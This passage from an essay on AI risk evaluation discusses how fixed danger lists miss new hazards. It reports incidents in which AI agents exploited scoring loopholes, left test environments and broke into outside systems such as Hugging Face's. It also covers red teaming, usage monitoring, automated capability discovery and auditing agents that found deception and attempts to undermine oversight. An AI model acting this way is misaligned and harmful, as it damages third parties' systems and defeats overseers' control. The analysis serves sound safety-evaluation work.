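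They had also named the main parts of the route. Tegmark and colleagues described a system that found flaws in how its programming work was scored and used them to pass without solving the problems. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues warned that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often. Anyone who combined these warnings with the 2024 scenario could have imagined an agent that breaks into a computer to do better on a test. But a list can name each part without prompting anyone to combine them, just as a chemical register can list a cleaning agent and a residue without showing that they react.

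The evidence about the setting is less clear. *Safety Cases* recommended harmless substitute tasks because a test could itself be dangerous, and it discussed keeping AI systems isolated. Bengio and colleagues' warning about loopholes was that testers might miss a dangerous ability before release, whereas in July the testing itself allowed the ability to do harm. Before July, someone may well have described a cybersecurity evaluation spilling over into another organisation's systems. Three documents are far too few to show that nobody did, and anyone who drew that conclusion from them would be making the manager's mistake.

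OpenAI had more specific evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack. The incident resembles many earlier failures of expert lists, in which someone had seen the hazard but the organisation didn't act on it.

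Even allowing for hindsight, the fact that a model has left its test environment once is direct evidence about how well that environment works. This evidence should count for much more than a general warning in a report.

Outsiders had far less to go on. By June 2026, Anthropic's models had already broken into a real company during a test, but Anthropic didn't disclose it until the end of July. Anyone who inferred in June that no such break-in had happened, because none had been reported, would have been wrong. OpenAI was also slow to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

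The known incidents are also only those that somebody noticed, so their count is a minimum. Hugging Face detected the attack and had the staff to investigate it, but a smaller organisation might have blamed an ordinary criminal or missed the attack entirely.

Inferring too much from the incidents would be just as wrong. They show that agents could break into real systems under reduced safeguards and that several isolation measures failed, but not that the same agents could cause a global catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that evidence for one step towards a disaster doesn't automatically support the remaining steps.

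### Searching without a fixed list

Tests designed around named dangers can't detect one that nobody has thought to name. The 2026 Singapore Consensus therefore calls for fast and exploratory searches beforehand, so that companies don't release models with risks their developers don't know about. Several existing methods let testers search first and categorize what they find afterwards.

In open-ended red teaming, people try to get harmful output from a system in whatever way they like. For a 2022 study, Anthropic had 324 paid participants make 38,961 attempts. The harmful answers ranged from offensive language to unethical advice that was harder to recognise. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes a more recent competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

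That figure can't be used to estimate how many different weaknesses the systems have, because thousands of successful attacks may exploit the same one. Participants also look for harms that they can imagine and that show up within a conversation. An afternoon of red teaming is unlikely to reveal that some people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot after using it for months.

Developers can look for harms of that kind in records of real use. Anthropic's Clio system, described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations, leaving out identifying details, then group similar summaries and label each group. Anthropic ran it on a million conversations to learn how people used Claude. The company has also used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, which would not have been obvious from any single conversation. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial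 conversations whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

That accuracy is for the overall mix, so it doesn't show whether Clio would detect one very rare and dangerous use. To protect privacy, Clio also discards groups with too few people, and a lone attacker could easily be in one of them. Grouping customers' conversations also wouldn't have revealed the attack on Hugging Face, because those agents were working inside OpenAI. OpenAI has since said that it will monitor its agents' written reasoning more closely.

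Public discussion can also be a source of warnings. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites a study of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where posts about attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before the mainstream press covered the subject. The researchers knew in hindsight which topic had turned out to matter, but someone reading the forum at the time would have had to pick it out from all the others that were becoming more common.

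In automated capability discovery, one AI model invents tasks, gives them to another model and judges the answers. It then uses the results to invent different tasks. Lu, Hu and Clune, who introduced the method in 2025, used it to generate thousands of tasks, which they grouped into dozens of kinds of ability and failure. The method can test skills that no human tester would have thought to examine. But the inventing model draws on what it learned in training, and the judging model may not recognise an unfamiliar danger. If both are similar to the model they are testing, all three may share blind spots.

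Automated auditing agents go further by holding long conversations with a model in simulated situations and following up on anything suspicious. In October 2025, Anthropic released an auditing tool called Petri and tried it on 14 models. The audits found cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. They still started from a list of 111 written instructions, each suggesting a situation to explore, though the agents can move well beyond that list as a conversation develops.

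Earlier that year, Anthropic had measured how often such agents find a real problem. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and had agents investigate it. A single agent identified the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. If those rates held for a new model with a 10 per cent chance of a similar flaw, finding nothing would lower that chance to 8.8 per cent after a single agent's search and 6.1 per cent after a combined search. Few other searches come with an estimate of how much they miss. But this estimate applies only to flaws like the one the researchers planted, which they had to think of first.
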